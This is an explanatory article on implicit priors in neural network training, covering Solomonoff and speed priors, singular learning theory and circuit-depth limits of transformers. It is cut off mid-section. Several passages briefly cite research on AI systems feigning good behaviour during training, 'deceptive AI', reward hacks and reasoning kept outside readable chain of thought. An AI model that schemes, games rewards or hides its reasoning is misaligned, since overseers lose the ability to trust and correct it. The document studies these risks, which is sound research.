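# Simplicity, speed and salience priors in neural network training: reward pressures, training biases and architectural limits

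## Three routes by which training comes to favour one solution over another

In machine learning, an implicit prior is anything other than training score that makes training more likely to end in one solution than another. Possible priors include preferences for simple solutions, fast solutions, and solutions built on whatever a system already represents prominently. AI safety researchers care about these preferences because two systems that perform equally well in training can behave very differently after deployment.

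### What happens in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Each of its layers takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the output to the next layer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

Training usually starts with random weights and improves them by gradient descent. A program measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples (the loss), works out which small change to each weight would lower that loss, and moves all the weights a little in that direction. It then repeats this with another batch. The method is usually called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, because the batches are random samples.

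The language models behind today's chatbots are mostly transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each pass through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token, a word or part of a word, which joins the input for the next pass. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, lets a model compute for much longer than a single forward pass allows.

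### Several solutions for one data set

The line y = x passes through the three data points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). So does the curve y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2), for any value of c, because the extra term is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3, the line gives 3, the curve with c = 1 gives 9, and the curve with c = −1 gives −3, but nothing in the data favours any of these answers.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a larger example of the same kind. A polynomial with many terms can fit points on a straight line perfectly with many different settings of its coefficients. If a penalty that grows with the order of the term is added, training chooses the straight line and uses higher-order terms only when they are needed to fit the data.

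Any network that copes with new inputs must prefer some of the solutions that fit its training data over others. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts that in 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples, and proved that a learner without bias can do no better than memorise. Researchers dispute which preferences networks have and where they come from.

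### Simplicity, speed and salience

A simplicity prior is a tendency to favour solutions that have a short description or take few parameters to encode. For example, a straight line is simpler than a cubic because it takes two coefficients to specify rather than four. Simplicity is less obvious to measure in a neural network. In *Scheming AIs*, an analysis of whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, Carlsmith (2023) separates two meanings: the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python, and the number of parameters the network uses to encode it. Carlsmith leans towards the parameter count, because training has to divide a limited number of parameters among the network's functions. Using "simpler" to mean just "more probable beforehand" is best avoided, because it makes a simplicity prior true by definition, so it predicts nothing.

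A speed prior is a tendency to favour solutions that need little computation, especially few sequential steps. A fast solution is not necessarily a short one. For example, a program can check whether a number below a million is prime by trying every possible divisor, which takes a few lines of code but a lot of computation, or by consulting a table of a million yes-or-no entries, which is enormous but needs only one lookup. A simplicity prior favours trying divisors, while a speed prior favours the table. The capitalised term "Speed Prior" refers to a specific formal proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A commenter under *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* objected to the looser usage, complaining that the post introduced the term as a technique against deceptive AI and ignored an idea that dated from 2000.

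A salience prior is a tendency to favour solutions built on features or concepts that the network already represents prominently or meets often in training. Suppose a language model is trained to sort customers' letters into complaints and praise, but by accident every complaint in the training set is in French and every letter of praise is in English. Sorting by language and sorting by tone then score equally well. If the model already represents a text's language more strongly than its tone, a salience prior would favour sorting by language. Salience overlaps with simplicity, since using a concept the network already has takes few extra parameters. But unlike a rule's length in Python, its salience depends on the network's history and so can vary from one network to another.

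### Is speed a prior at all?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, December 2025) gives an account of how training shapes the motives of AI systems. It separates selection by reward from "implicit priors", which cover everything else, and lists speed among the priors. A commenter doubted that speed belonged there, arguing that slowness can count against a way of thinking only if it lowers reward, in which case speed is another selection pressure.

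The objection is a good one, because a reinforcement learning update depends on the scores of the model's outputs. If a quick computation and a slow one produce the same outputs and scores, it is hard to see how slowness could affect the update.

Mallen conceded the point for some cases, such as a length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer outputs, but had two others in mind. The first is a transformer's depth, which is part of the network's design and puts a hard upper bound on how many computations can follow one another within a forward pass. The second is SGD, though Mallen said only that its details "might" produce some bias towards shorter chains of computation. When another reader asked about recent research on such priors, Mallen knew of very little and pointed to a project proposal for studying "simplicity, speed, and salience priors".

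The bound on depth applies only to serial depth within a single pass, meaning the number of computation steps that must happen one after another. A model that writes an intermediate result into its chain of thought can read it back and continue from it. The layers therefore restrict opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through readable intermediate text.

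Carlsmith had drawn part of this distinction two years earlier. In the "contributors to reward" frame, simplicity and speed matter only insofar as they raise the score. Simplicity can do so because a solution that uses fewer parameters leaves more free for work that earns reward. In the "extra criteria" frame, training selects for simplicity or speed in addition to reward, so it would favour the simpler of two solutions with the same score. Carlsmith allows that the disadvantages of slow reasoning could be understood in either frame. In effect, the commenter holds that only the "contributors to reward" frame makes sense for speed.

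Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, suggested to Carlsmith that the frames are two views of one question: which solution scores best at a given level of bias, or which solution the bias most favours at a given score. Carlsmith was not convinced, and compared the case to a house buyer who is known to hunt hard for the lowest price but also has some hazy other tastes. The way to predict that buyer's purchase is to look at the prices. A more practical reason to keep the frames apart is that a developer can change the reward without changing the optimiser, or the reverse.

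Neither frame has a natural place for Mallen's bound on depth. A computation that needs more layers than the network has does not score badly, and it does not lose a tie. It was never among the candidates. That leaves three routes by which training can come to favour a solution:

- Reward pressure is a preference that acts only because the favoured solution scores better on the reward or loss. It vanishes when the scores are equal.
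- Training bias is a soft preference that comes from the initial weights, the shape of parameter space or the optimiser. It acts even between solutions that score equally, and a large enough difference in reward can outweigh it.
- An architectural limit is a bound on what the network can compute at all. No amount of reward overcomes it, and only a different network (or permission to write out the reasoning) does.

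Training bias and architectural limits are both implicit priors. Reward pressure is not, because it works through the score.

An older pair of machine learning terms partly matches this division. Wilson contrasts "restriction biases", which rule solutions out, with "soft inductive biases", which rank solutions without excluding any. Restriction biases correspond to architectural limits, while soft biases can belong to either of the other two routes. Wilson's penalty on high-order terms is part of the loss, so it counts as reward pressure here, but Wilson also counts preferences that the architecture induces without a penalty as soft biases. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) likewise groups penalty terms with skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer. Evidence for a "soft bias" may therefore be evidence for either reward pressure or a training bias.

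Each of the three preferences could in principle arise by each route. Several of the mechanisms in this table are conjectures.

| | Reward pressure | Training bias | Architectural limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A simple solution frees parameters for other work that earns reward | Random initial weights may already favour simple functions | The network has too few parameters for the complicated solution |
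| Speed | A length penalty lowers the score of long outputs | SGD may lean towards short chains of computation | The network has too few layers for the long computation |
| Salience | A familiar feature gives more reliable answers | Early attempts use the familiar feature more often, and training builds on them | The rival feature never reaches the network, like colour in a greyscale photograph |

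Reward pressure can also change behaviour that was never directly rewarded or penalised. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. The questions differed only in their labels. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only label-A questions, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, even though correct answers to label-B questions had never been penalised. Training on label B instead produced the reverse. The researchers built in the two characters on purpose, so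 the experiment shows that this effect can happen, but not how often it does.

### Ten-to-one odds

An invented example shows how the routes combine. Let solution A be a quick rule and solution B a longer computation that earns slightly more reward. At the start, training bias makes A ten times as likely as B. Suppose that B's advantage in reward raises its odds relative to A by 1% with every update. The two become equally likely after n updates, where 1.01^n = 10, so n = ln 10 / ln 1.01, or about 230. After another 230 updates, B is ten times as likely as A.

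In this arithmetic, starting odds have a fairly small effect on how long B takes to catch up. If A began a thousand times as likely as B, instead of ten times, B would need about 690 updates, only three times as many. The size of the reward advantage matters more. If it were 0.1% per update instead of 1%, B would need about 2,300 updates to close the original ten-to-one gap. If the architecture cannot express B, its odds start at zero and stay there however long training goes on, because each update only multiplies them.

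The calculation has the form of Bayesian updating, in which a prior belief multiplied by the weight of the evidence gives a new belief. Mallen and Shlegeris use the same comparison and call it rough. One difference is that a Bayesian prior enters once, at the start, while a bias in the optimiser can act at every step. If SGD's bias towards A cut B's net growth from 1% to 0.6%, B would need about 385 updates to catch up. If the bias cancelled the whole 1%, B would never catch up.

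Ties are a worse problem for the analogy. Between two hypotheses that explain the evidence equally well, Bayesian updating leaves the odds where they were. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that a basic form of reinforcement learning does something else. They considered a model that mixes several fixed ways of behaving, each with a probability p and an average reward r, and that learns only the mixing weights. With r̄ for the current average reward, the odds of A over B change as follows:

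$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = p_A(r_A-\bar r) - p_B(r_B-\bar r)$$

If A and B earn the same reward and some worse option still has nonzero probability, the right-hand side is positive whenever A is more likely than B. A's lead grows, even though the reward does not distinguish between them, because the model tries A more often and so A receives more of the reinforcement. The research group Geodesic calls this a "rich-get-richer" effect in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) and gives a more elementary proof.

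The same equation can temporarily favour the solution that earns less. Suppose A earns 0.8 and B earns 1, with starting probabilities of 10% and 1%, and the remaining 89% of attempts fail and earn nothing. The average reward is 0.09. A's term is 0.10 × 0.71 = 0.071 and B's is 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.0091, so A pulls further ahead. B eventually wins in this model, because exact gradient updates always converge on the highest reward, but a developer who stopped early would see only A. The steady percentage growth in the invented example comes from different equations, the replicator dynamics that biologists use for competing types in a population. *Physics of RL* (2026), another toy model of reinforcement learning, comes close to that form. It is not known which equations better describe the training of a large language model.

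Real training also works from a limited number of attempts, so chance affects which solution it favours. When Geodesic simulated runs that all began with two equally good solutions at equal probability, some runs drifted to one and some to the other, depending on which happened to come up in the first few steps. Larger batches and smaller updates made the runs differ less. A single training run is therefore weak evidence for or against a bias.

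A low starting probability can also look like an architectural limit. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model tries, and a solution with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt will almost certainly not turn up in a million attempts. Mallen and Shlegeris suspect that many late-2025 models finished training without learning certain reward hacks, ways to score well without doing the task, because they never happened to try them. A few demonstrations could make such a solution likely enough for training to reinforce, but they would not help a network perform a computation that needs more layers than the network has.

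## The mathematics of simplicity and speed priors

The ten-to-one starting odds in the invented example were arbitrary. Theoretical computer science offers rules for setting such odds from the length and running time of programs. Mathematicians have only partly answered whether a neural network's odds resemble the odds given by any of these rules.

### Weighing programs by their length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer (one that can run any program) print x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record prints it.

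In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior built on the same idea. Suppose that a universal computer reads its program from a tape whose bits come from coin tosses. The chance that the tape begins with a particular program p, of length |p|, is 2^(−|p|). The Solomonoff prior of x is the chance that the computer prints something beginning with x, which is a sum over all the programs that do so:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\to x}2^{-|p|}$$

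A program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. To predict the next bit, the method compares M for the data followed by 0 with M for the data followed by 1. It eventually learns any pattern that a computer can generate, but no computer can carry it out. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains why no computable predictor can learn all of these patterns, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can construct a computable sequence that it never learns by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2.

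### Adding the running time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin's complexity measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time t to the length:

$$Kt(x)=\min_{p}\{|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)\}$$

Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as one extra bit of program.

Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, published in 2002, starts from a postulate about time. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, puts it, all the strings that no method can compute within time t should together have a prior probability at most inversely proportional to t. The prior comes from a coin-tossing computer like Solomonoff's, but with a time allowance. Whenever the allowance runs out, a toss of heads doubles it and tails ends the run. Each new bit of program halves it. A program of length |p| that runs for t steps thus needs about |p| + log₂ t heads to keep going, and its own |p| bits must also come up correctly. Length counts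 twice. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that, up to a constant factor, the result is

$$S(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

They also proposed a variant that follows Kt more directly by giving each program a weight of 2^(−|p|)/t. Both priors are computable, though not in polynomial time.

### A slow program against a table

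Suppose the data are 1,000 bits long. A 100-bit program generates them, but it takes 2^40 steps (about a trillion), nearly all of them before it prints anything. A lookup table also generates them. It consists of a 20-bit instruction to print whatever follows, then the 1,000 bits themselves, and it takes 2,048 steps. The last column of the table below repeats the comparison for only the first 110 bits of the data, where the lookup table is 130 bits long and takes 256 steps. All values in the table below are in bits, and a value one bit lower means twice the weight.

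| Measure | Cost of a program | Slow program | Table, 1,000 bits of data | Table, 110 bits of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior | length | 100 | 1,020 | 130 |
| Kt and its prior | length + log₂ time | 140 | 1,031 | 138 |
| Schmidhuber's Speed Prior | 2 × length + log₂ time | 240 | 2,051 | 268 |
| Speed alone | log₂ time | 40 | 11 | 8 |

The Speed Prior favours the slow program over the long table by 1,811 bits, nearly twice the Solomonoff prior's margin of 920. Kt also favours the slow program on the full data, but narrowly favours the table on the short stretch. Ranking by speed alone is the only method here that favours the table in both cases.

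On long sequences, the Speed Prior and its Kt variant favor faster programs even when they are somewhat longer. Suppose one program needs n³ steps to print n bits, and another is 30 bits longer but needs only n steps. The second is faster by a factor of n², which outweighs its extra length once n passes 2^15 (about 33,000) under the Kt variant, or 2^30 (about a billion) under the Speed Prior. Filan and colleagues proved the general result for their variant: as the sequence grows, programs much slower than the fastest contribute a vanishing share of the total. A lookup table can't gain the same advantage, because it gets longer with every bit of data and loses at least half its weight each time, so these priors can still learn. On a sequence that some program generates in polynomial time, a predictor based on either prior makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's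 length.

### Speed alone leads to memorisation

Without the length term, a speed prior doesn't penalize lookup tables for their size. Suppose a training set has 1,000 random inputs of 100 bits each, and the correct label says whether more than half of the bits are ones. Any procedure that follows this rule has to read at least 50 bits. A decision tree, which reads one bit at a time and branches on its value, can tell the 1,000 inputs apart after about ten well-chosen reads, because 2^10 is 1,024, and then return the stored label. The tree is about five times as fast as the true rule and fits the training data perfectly, but on a new input it ignores about 90 of the 100 bits.

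A stronger speed prior does not help a learner generalise, because many equally fast lookup tables fit the same data and disagree on all other inputs. Mitchell's 1980 proof implies that a learner with no further preference among these tables can do no better than memorise the data.

A network can also run a lookup table in parallel, using one wide layer to compare the input with every stored example at once. This takes very few sequential steps but many parameters. A preference for shallow computation will therefore favour memorisation unless something else, such as a limit on parameters, discourages large tables.

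### Why simple functions might fill more of parameter space

Ordinary training code does not measure program length. A simplicity prior could arise anyway if simple functions have more implementations than complicated ones.

There are 2^1,000 programs of exactly 1,000 bits. If a function needs only 100 bits of code and the computer ignores the other 900, then 2^900 of these programs compute it, so a program chosen uniformly at random computes it with probability 2^(−100). For a function that needs 200 bits, the probability is 2^(−200). Choosing uniformly among programs of one length therefore reproduces Solomonoff's weights.

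In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss the idea that a network's parameter settings play the role of these programs. For instance, if all the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing what the network computes. Functions that leave many weights free fill more of parameter space, so a random setting is more likely to implement one of them. Of the three routes, this would be a training bias, which comes from the shape of parameter space.

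For a universal computer, the claim is a theorem. Levin's coding theorem says that the probability of getting x from a random program equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor. Most input-output maps in science are not universal computers, and K itself is uncomputable. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, therefore derived a weaker bound:

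$$P(x)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}$$

Here P(x) is the probability that a random input produces the output x, and K̃(x) is an estimate of x's complexity, usually from a compression algorithm. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x.

The proof uses each output's probability to construct a description of it. Anyone who knows the map can run it on every input, list the outputs with their probabilities, and assign the shortest codes to the most likely outputs. An output with probability 1/1,024 then gets a code of about 11 bits. So any likely output has a short description given the map, and if the map is simple, the output is simple too.

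This last step requires a map that takes few bits to describe. The bound also requires many more inputs than outputs, a large number of outputs, and a nonlinear map. The outputs must not be mostly pseudorandom, because these compress poorly and so are rated complex even when a short program generates them. Dingle and colleagues found the predicted pattern in the folding of RNA molecules 55 letters long, where fewer than 0.1% of the possible structures account for half of all sequences. However, a strong preference for a few outputs is not enough to show a preference for simple ones. A map built from a random 32 × 32 matrix was just as lopsided, but its likely outputs were not simple, because the matrix itself takes many bits to describe.

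The bound is also only an upper limit, so although it prevents any complex output from being common, it allows simple outputs to be rare. It doesn't guarantee that a typical output is simple either, because outputs of complexity 40 may together make up most of the total probability even if each has a probability of at most 2^(−40).

The bound can be applied to a network by treating parameter settings as inputs and the functions they implement as outputs. Experiments that sample random networks test how well it fits. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) also cites a theorem about one kind of simplicity. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that functions a narrow network can compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's parameter space. Narrow networks resemble small circuits, but whether the bias extends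 to all short programs is still an open question.

### Counting the parameters that matter

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how much of parameter space a solution fills. Let V(ε) be the fraction of parameter space in which the loss is within ε of the best possible. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. A small λ means that many parameter settings stay within ε of the best loss even when ε is small.

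In an ordinary statistical model, every parameter has one right value. Near that value the loss grows with the square of the error, so halving ε narrows the acceptable range of each parameter by a factor of √2, and each parameter therefore adds ½ to λ. This makes twice λ an effective number of parameters. In a neural network, many different settings give the same function, so the effective number can be far below the actual number.

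A tiny network that computes a·tanh(bx) has two weights, a and b. To produce a particular nonzero curve, training has to fix both weights, so λ = 1. The network outputs zero everywhere if either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other, so λ = ½ for the zero function.

Watanabe's main formula gives the total cost, in units of log-probability, that a Bayesian learner assigns to n training examples. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state it in full. Without the smaller terms it is

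$$F_n\approx nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n$$

where L_n(w₀) is the average loss at the best setting. With 10,000 examples, log n is about 9.2, so the complexity term is 4.6 for the zero function and 9.2 for the curve. If the two fit equally well, the zero function comes out roughly 100 times as probable. The curve overtakes it only by fitting the whole data set better by more than 4.6 units. As with the ten-to-one odds, a steady advantage in fit eventually wins, because it grows with n while the complexity term grows only with log n.

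### From programs to networks

Watanabe's formula assumes that all examples come independently from one distribution, which is a serious restriction for anyone worried about a model that behaves well in training and differently afterwards. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) removes this assumption by adapting the proof of Solomonoff's error bound.

A Bayesian learner can start by giving equal weight to every program of some fixed length, then update the weights by Bayes' rule as examples arrive. If one of these programs generates the data and has complexity C, the programs equivalent to it together start with at least 2^(−C) of the total weight. Their share grows whenever the weighted mixture of all programs predicts worse than they do, but it cannot exceed 1. The mixture's total expected error is therefore at most C bits more than the unavoidable error from randomness in the data, however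 many examples there are.

A similar bound holds when every program is limited to a certain running time and amount of memory. The true source of the data may not fit within these limits, but the mixture still does almost as well as any program that does fit, again with a gap of at most that program's complexity. That some program within the limits predicts well is an assumption about the world. Bushnaq observes that this assumption often seems to hold, but admits to not knowing why.

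Finally, replace programs with the parameter settings of a network, spread evenly over a box. For any setting w\* and any tolerance ε, the Bayesian learner's total error over N examples is at most

$$\text{error of }w^*+C(w^*,\epsilon)+N\epsilon$$

The middle term is −log₂ of the fraction of the box where the log-probability of every label, for every possible input, is within ε of its value under w\*. Suppose about one setting in a million (2^(−20)) agrees with w\* to within 0.001 bits. Over 10,000 examples, the learner then does at most 20 + 10,000 × 0.001 = 30 bits worse than w\* in total.

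Because the condition covers every possible input, the bound still holds when the input distribution changes. The condition is also stricter than the one in singular learning theory, which requires only a low average loss on the training distribution. Two solutions that agree throughout training but differ elsewhere have separate volumes, and a Bayesian learner's odds between them equal the ratio of those volumes.

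### What remains conjecture

The proof compares a network with its own best parameter settings. It does not show that short programs fill large volumes, which a Solomonoff-like prior would require. Bushnaq splits this missing step into two conjectures.

One claim is that induction over programs can do as well as the network, apart from the extra bits needed to describe the architecture. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true, and Troiani and Murfet have since proved a version for programs with no limits on time or memory. They showed that the data's code length under the Solomonoff prior is at most nL_n(w₀) + λ log n, ignoring smaller terms, plus a constant for describing the model. This is because Solomonoff's sum already includes a program that picks parameters at random and then generates data from them. Their theorem covers models that satisfy certain conditions, such as giving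 every outcome at least some minimum probability.

The other conjecture is that the network can do as well as any short program. Bushnaq thinks this is false for some architectures. In the proof, a "network" is any family of functions with adjustable parameters. This includes polynomials, and an even spread over polynomials probably looks nothing like an even spread over programs. The conjecture is most likely to hold for architectures that can imitate a general computer with limited time and memory, such as recurrent networks, which feed their results back in, and transformers that write out a chain of thought. Even for these transformers, it has been hard to prove, because parameters that a program does not need still interfere with the computation. Bushnaq's attempts end with program length multiplied by a factor above 1. If that factor were 1.5, a 100-bit program could get as little weight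 as a 150-bit one.

But for a network that makes only one pass, Bushnaq's earlier sketch *Proof idea* suggests that the learning coefficient has more to do with circuit size, the number of elementary operations in a computation laid out without loops. A program that runs longer needs a larger circuit, so a simplicity prior in this kind of network is partly a speed prior. Without loops, the slow program from the worked example would need about a trillion operations and the table only about a thousand, so a prior on circuit size would favor the table.

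*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) connects neural networks to circuit size without relying on Bayesian learning. It considers residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a running total, and functions that take a lot of computation to approximate accurately. For these, a weighted sum of the parameters' sizes tracks the size of the smallest adequate circuit. The match is loose. Minimising the sum guarantees only a circuit of roughly the square of the smallest size, which could mean a million operations where a thousand would be enough. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it is not yet clear whether practical training methods minimise this sum.

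### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the computer that runs the programs. The usual defence is that, by the invariance theorem, changing computers changes K(x) by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. But Sterkenburg argues that this constant matters. For any one sequence, a suitable choice of computer can change the complexity by any amount. For example, in a language with a one-bit command for printing the 1,000-bit table, the table would rank ahead of the slow program.

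Ebtekar and colleagues respond by defining simplicity relative to what the learner already knows. They measure description length on a computer that can consult all of this knowledge, which they call the learner's "information vantage point". For example, a reader who knows where to find a copy of *Hamlet* needs only a few words to specify its text, while a reader who has never encountered the play needs a long description. They prove that another predictor can substantially outperform Solomonoff induction from this vantage point only if its code already contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks.

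They suggest that a pretrained network's vantage point could include its weights. A salience prior would then be a simplicity prior in the network's language. This is a good defence of Solomonoff induction as an ideal of prediction, but it is less useful for forecasting what a particular network will learn, because that would require measuring description length in that network's language.

A commenter under *Proof idea* objected that Kolmogorov complexity enters these results only if someone chooses prior weights of 2^(−K). Error bounds of Solomonoff's type hold for any prior that gives the truth some weight. Bushnaq's later derivation answers this objection for programs, because it starts with equal weights and duplicate programs create the preference for simplicity. For networks, the objection stands until someone proves the second conjecture for a realistic architecture.

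### Can training get there?

These volume results concern random parameter settings or Bayesian learners, which weigh all of parameter space at once. Gradient descent instead follows a path from one starting point and can miss a solution that fills a large volume.

Simplicity and speed priors do not measure learnability, which is whether a series of small improvements leads to the solution. For example, suppose two locks each have a ten-digit combination. One clicks whenever a single digit is right, so opening it takes at most 100 trials. The other gives no sign until all ten digits are right, so opening it can take ten billion trials. The two combinations are equally long and equally quick to enter, so neither prior distinguishes them.

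In the discussion by Lucius and colleagues, Kaarel gives the wheel as an example of a simple idea that evolution struggles to find because evolution searches locally. Dmitry argues that any solution a network reaches needs a "learning story" connecting it to a generic starting point, and that the solution a Bayesian prior favours most is not learnable in any interesting real-world setting. Parity tasks, where a partly correct answer scores no better than chance, are the standard example. On this view, training favours efficient solutions, but only among small changes to what the network already computes. Dmitry expects the resulting solutions to be more modular than the most efficient one.

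Lucius Bushnaq agreed and described the original argument as a simplified first story. *Proof idea* suggests how part of that argument might still hold. At each step of training, simple changes to the network's computation correspond to far more parameter settings than complicated ones, so training would tend to make simple updates. This would favour solutions made of simple pieces that each lower the loss on their own. The starting point would also matter, because the solutions within a few simple changes of a pretrained network differ from those within a few simple changes of a random one. Neither the coding-theorem bound nor Bushnaq's assigns probabilities to such sequences of updates.

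## What a fixed number of layers makes impossible

A fixed number of layers rules out some computations entirely, unlike the priors in the last section. Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, can help identify these computations. However, several common claims about transformers still rest on unproved conjectures.

### A forward pass as a circuit

A Boolean circuit consists of gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, wired so that signals run only from the inputs towards the output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates on the same level can work at once, so depth measures how long a computation takes when parallel hardware is unlimited.

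A transformer's forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position in the text collects a weighted sum of information from other positions, and a feedforward step, which processes each position separately. A longer text adds positions to process in parallel but does not add layers.

With gates that take two inputs, adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds of pairwise addition, and a longer text needs more. But circuits of threshold gates can add up n numbers in a fixed number of levels. A threshold gate accepts any number of inputs and outputs 1 if more than a set number of them are 1. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows polynomially with n, the length of the input. The depth can be 5 or 5,000, as long as it is the same for every n.

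William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that any yes-or-no problem a log-precision transformer can solve in one forward pass is in TC0. Log precision means that the network stores each value in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. London and Kanade report in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that David Chiang later extended the result to polynomially many bits, so the limit does not come from coarse rounding.

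### Which limits are proved

This result matters only if interesting problems lie outside TC0. Mathematicians do know of problems outside AC0, a provably smaller class of constant-depth circuits that have AND and OR gates with any number of inputs but no threshold gates. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. A transformer that stores every number with a fixed number of bits, however long the text, stays within AC0, so it provably cannot compute the parity of arbitrarily long inputs in one pass.

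Less is known about the classes above TC0. TC0 lies inside NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. NC1 lies inside P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that all three classes differ, but nobody has proved even that TC0 differs from P.

On 10 August 2026, the entry *TC0 wires* in an online catalogue of open problems still listed the separation of TC0 from NC1 as unproved. The known lower bounds are very weak. A threshold circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + 2.41^(−d)) wires to compute the parity of n bits. For depth 5 and a million bits, that is about 1.2 million wires, hardly more than one per bit. But a modest improvement might be enough. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved that TC0 and NC1 differ if a bound of the same form holds for one of the hardest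 problems in NC1 when 2.41 is replaced by every constant above 1, however close to 1.

Nobody has even shown that threshold circuits fail on some problem in NEXP, a very large class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) call this a "Big Open Problem". It concerns circuits that can be designed separately for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, however, places transformers in a narrower version of TC0, in which one simple procedure builds the circuits for all lengths. A computer can solve every problem in this version with memory proportional to log n, and it can provably solve more problems with polynomial memory. Such transformers therefore cannot solve some of those additional problems in one pass, though none of these is known to lie in P.

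Whether TC0 and NC1 differ apparently remains an open question, although AI systems settled many famous questions in theoretical computer science in autumn 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of AI-written results as of 7 October, includes no proof that separates the two classes. In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns circuits of additions and multiplications. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

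### Composing 1,024 shuffles

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a model receives a list of 1,024 shuffles. Each shuffle is a permutation, a rule for rearranging the cups. The model must give the cups' final order.

The obvious method applies the shuffles one at a time. If each layer applied one shuffle, a 100-layer network would fail on a list of 101 shuffles.

A faster method merges shuffles, because two in a row amount to a single shuffle. If the first moves the cup in place 1 to place 3, and the second moves the cup in place 3 to place 2, then together they move the cup in place 1 to place 2. The network can merge shuffles 1 and 2, shuffles 3 and 4, and so on, all at once, which leaves 512 shuffles. The next round leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. Both methods take about 1,000 operations, but this tree of merges needs only ten steps in sequence, and doubling the length of the list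 adds only one more.

Attention could carry out a version of this. In the first round, each position merges its shuffle with the one just before it. In later rounds, it merges its result with the result from two positions back, then four, then eight, until the last position covers the whole list. If each round took two layers, 100 layers could handle 2^50 shuffles, far more than any text contains. A fixed number of layers therefore need not limit a network to one step per layer. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks use such shortcuts.

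In the 1980s David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, every transformer of fixed depth must therefore fail once the list of shuffles is long enough. That length may be far beyond any real input, because the theorem is about growth and doesn't establish how many shuffles it takes for a particular network to fail. The problem also gets easier with fewer cups. With two, each shuffle either swaps them or leaves them alone, so the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a threshold circuit can compute at constant depth.

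The model can also write down the order of the cups after each shuffle. Each forward pass then only has to read the last order and apply one more shuffle. A shallow network can do this, but it has to write 1,024 orders. A network that also merges shuffles can write fewer. If it merges 32 shuffles in five rounds and uses a sixth to apply the result to the last written order, it needs to write only 32 orders.

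### Written reasoning and filler tokens

In a transformer, each layer can use results from earlier positions, but only those computed in lower layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, so a model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning can run a thousand forward passes in series.

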